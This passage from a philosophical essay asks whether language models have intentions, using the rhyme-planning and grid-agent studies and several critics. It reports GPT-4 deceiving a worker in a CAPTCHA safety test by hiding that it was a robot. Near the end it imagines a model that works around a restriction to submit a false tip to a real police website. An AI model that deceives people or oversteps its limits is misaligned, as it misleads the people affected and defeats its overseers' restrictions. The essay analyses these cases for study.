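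The behavioural version avoids this assumption but applies too widely. If the sun warms a room, its thermostat leaves the heating off, so by this test the thermostat seems to intend a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. They also set aside intentions for the future, so a system could pass the test without deciding in advance what to do or ruling out a conflicting plan.

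The test is also difficult to apply to language models, because researchers usually fix an outcome by describing it in the prompt, and the description can change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to what it originally intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence may have made clear what the instructions were for, or led the model to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

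### A rhyme chosen in advance

Another approach is to look for intentions inside the model. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, distinguishes accounts of AI agency that rely on patterns of behaviour from those that require real internal representations. Williams takes the internal approach in "Intention-like representations in language models?" and reports in the abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, that language models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

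Williams explains the argument in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. The paper looks for five features of intentions, and leans heavily on Bratman for the last two:

- They are directive.
- They can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
- They can be abstract, like an intention to get a well-paid job, or detailed, like a dancer's intention to make a particular movement.
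- They involve commitment.
- They play a part in planning.

One candidate is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues found in language models. If a prompt lists pairs such as "young, old" and "big, small" and then gives the word "up", a model will usually answer "down". Todd's team extracted a pattern of activity, the function vector, that helps to produce this behaviour. When they added it while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples, the model answered "rare". The same vector can thus lead to many different answers, each the opposite of the word given. This is roughly the flexibility that Zina Ward requires, so the vector may represent the task. But it seems more like an instruction the model is following than a decision, since nothing suggests that it settles a choice between competing tasks.

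The other candidate comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model may continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a feature for "rabbit", meaning a pattern of activity that promotes that word, was already active before the second line began, so the model had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. Suppressing this feature made the line unlikely to end in "rabbit". The feature also influenced the earlier words in the line, which have to lead up to "rabbit" for the line to make sense.

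This is good evidence of planning. The model seems to have represented an end and then chosen words that led to it, and the researchers tested the representation's effects directly. They also described a feature for rhyming with "it" that activated features for several suitable words, which looks like a simple step from an end to possible means.

It is less clear that the "rabbit" feature is directive. A model that predicts other people's poems must also predict their rhymes, so the feature could be a forecast. Williams points out that a model isn't writing anything while it reads a prompt, and the feature may then only describe what is likely to come. When the model writes, the feature steers its output, so it may be both descriptive and directive, like a honeybee's dance.

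Training history matters because it may determine what the feature is for. During next-token prediction, the model never writes a line of its own. If that were the only training, the feature's effect on writing might be a useful side effect of its role in prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own text, so training could preserve a feature because of how it steers the writing. Williams concludes that some models' states may have directive functions selected by training, while others only play a directive causal role. The rhyme experiment shows what the feature does, but not which kind of training preserved it or why.

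Williams thinks models do worst on commitment. At the end of the first line, features for "grab it" and "habit" were active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them influenced what followed. Because the model samples each word, it might end the next line with "rabbit" on most attempts and "habit" on others. These competing alternatives are more like Nora's desires before she made up her mind than like an intention. Williams suspects that this is fundamental to how such models work, because nudging the output towards several possibilities is usually good enough for the task.

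Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a choice made at random can constrain everything that comes after it. If a model writes "I'll fix the parser first", every later step can use that decision, much as a person can refer back to a plan on a whiteboard. The model's commitment may then lie partly in the text rather than in any single pattern of activity.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a possible early case. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then misled the worker. People had set the overall goal, but the plan to deceive arose along the way. Researchers could test whether the written sentence guided the deception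 by changing it and seeing whether the reply changed too, since a written resolution that makes no difference to later behaviour isn't an intention.

### An agent with a map and a key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with a search for internal plans. The agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a small grid and chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

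The researchers then removed the door. This resembles the causal test for intention, because it guarantees the passage that the agent had needed the key for. If the agent fetches keys only as a means, it should now leave the key alone, and in 83 per cent of runs it did. But 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. So it seems to have treated the key mainly as a means, but also to have had some attraction to keys themselves. The researchers suggest that this attraction may have come from text about games, where keys are usually useful.

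They also trained probes to read the agent's beliefs about the grid from its activations. The decoded maps were blurred, with about 70 per cent of squares correct, but they were roughly right about where the agent and the goal were. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests the agent was often pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of the grid. However, two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87 per cent compared with 83).

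The researchers used another probe to try to read the agent's plan before its first move. It got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing, though some of this advantage may arise because routes often continue in a straight line. More seriously, the researchers couldn't reliably change the agent's behaviour by altering its activations. They succeeded only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The evidence that these plans guide behaviour is therefore weaker than it is for the rhyme.

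Even a perfectly decoded plan might not be an intention, because the agent might not be committed to it. An agent that worked out the best move afresh at every square could still follow a sensible route from start to finish. Researchers could test for commitment by interrupting an agent partway along one of two routes and making the other equally good. An agent that had settled on a route should usually stay with it, while one that decided afresh would often switch.

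### Doubts about models' intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye hold that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning, and argue that language models have no suitable ones. The intentions they require can be simple. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the words are about a flying mammal rather than a piece of sports equipment if a thought about the mammal led the speaker to say them. An implicit intention of this sort needs no theory of language, and a child can have one.

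They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even this. Splitting text into tokens discards information about meaning, so "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. The same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and it has no information that its numbers stand for words. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it has any intentions, they are only intentions to predict tokens. Finally, the random choice among tokens can produce inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas a speaker choosing between wordings is normally choosing between ways of saying the same thing.

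The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that the model starts with. Later layers combine that vector with information from the surrounding words, so the activity for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The point about proteins would apply to brains too, since nothing in a nerve impulse shows whether it came from the eye or the ear. Inferring that a model can only intend to predict tokens repeats the redescription fallacy, and the inference is even weaker for models trained with reinforcement learning, where there is often no correct next token to predict. The argument about randomness is better, and it matches Williams's worry about commitment.

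Their standard for implicit intentions may also be easier to meet than they suppose. If a model has a state that is about the flying mammal and explains why it writes "bat", the model seems to meet the requirement they set for the speaker at the window. The disagreement is then again over whether the model's states are about the world or only about words.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) sets a lower standard still. It suggests that a speaker may need only a "lightweight" intention to use words as the community does, and leaves open whether models have one. Against the objection that intending takes consciousness or goals of one's own, the paper warns that we shouldn't expect more of models than of children, who refer to things successfully without any clear idea of a language community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears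 the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer referring to the emperor. The example shows that how a speaker means to use a word matters, but also that little is needed to go on using it in the ordinary way.

Another doubt is whether looking inside a model can reveal attitudes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise the method of listing the features of an attitude and then searching for an internal state that has them. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may act on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it. A probe that finds the states a model treats as true could be detecting either attitude. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes, because belief responds to evidence, while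 acceptance also depends on the stakes.

The same reasoning applies to the rhyme. At one moment, a forecast, an inclination and an intention might all look like an active feature for "rabbit". They differ in how they behave over time, for example when an obstacle appears or a conflicting plan becomes attractive. But behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an intention either, as GPT-4's refusal to repeat its translation shows. Friedman and Duede recommend combining tools that look inside models with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings. The study of the grid agent is a modest example of this approach.

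Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world than that the models act on those representations as people act on beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede report that they find the recent evidence on this unclear. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues gives one reason for caution. It suggests that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules, not a few general principles. An intention should combine with whatever the agent learns. If Nora learned that the paint shop had closed, her intention would lead her to look for another one. Rules that each cover a particular kind of position might produce the usual steps without this flexibility.

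### A false tip to the police

An imaginary case shows how these criteria work together. Suppose an AI company is evaluating one of its models, and the model works around a restriction and submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a real police website. The company might well call this unintended.

"Unintended" here would mean that the company didn't intend what the model did. We can infer little about the model from that, because a drinks machine that drops two cans also does something its makers didn't intend, even though the machine has no intentions. To apply the causal test, we have to specify the outcome. The model might have intended to submit the form, to give the police a tip, or to make the police believe something false.

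Suppose also that the model's task was to fill in and submit a form. If it would have stopped on learning that the form had already been submitted, it intended to submit the form. To test whether it intended to deceive the police, we could guarantee that somebody else would mislead them in the same way. If the model still submitted the form, misleading the police wasn't its reason, and the deception was a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. The model might still have intended the false details as a means, because the form wouldn't go through with empty boxes.

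What the model intended also depends on what it believed. It might have taken the website for a mock-up built for the evaluation. If so, like Louis, who didn't know whom he was running over, it didn't fully know what it was doing, and it would have intended to submit a form but not to tell the police anything. Repeating the task with clear evidence that the site was real would help test this, although the evidence might also remind the model to be careful, as the mention of C-4 may have reminded GPT-4.

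Bratman's roles set a higher standard. Working around a restriction is some evidence of an intention, because the model keeps the outcome fixed and looks for another means. Zina Ward requires this kind of flexibility of a directive representation. But a model with only a habit of trying the next available button could also get past one obstacle. To show that the model had settled on submitting the form, we would need to see it work around several different obstacles and pass up a tempting alternative task. The incident alone would give us some reason to suspect that the model intended to submit the form, but very little reason to suspect that it intended to deceive the police.

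If the model intended to submit the form, training could help explain how that intention got its content. Although no earlier state had been about this form, a new plan could get a derived proper function from the mechanism that produced it, as the chameleon's new skin pattern does, if reinforcement learning had preserved that mechanism because it formed plans and carried them out. People would still have given the instruction to fill in a form, but the intention needn't be theirs. An employee who posts a letter on a manager's orders also intends to post it, and can post it to an address the manager never had in mind.
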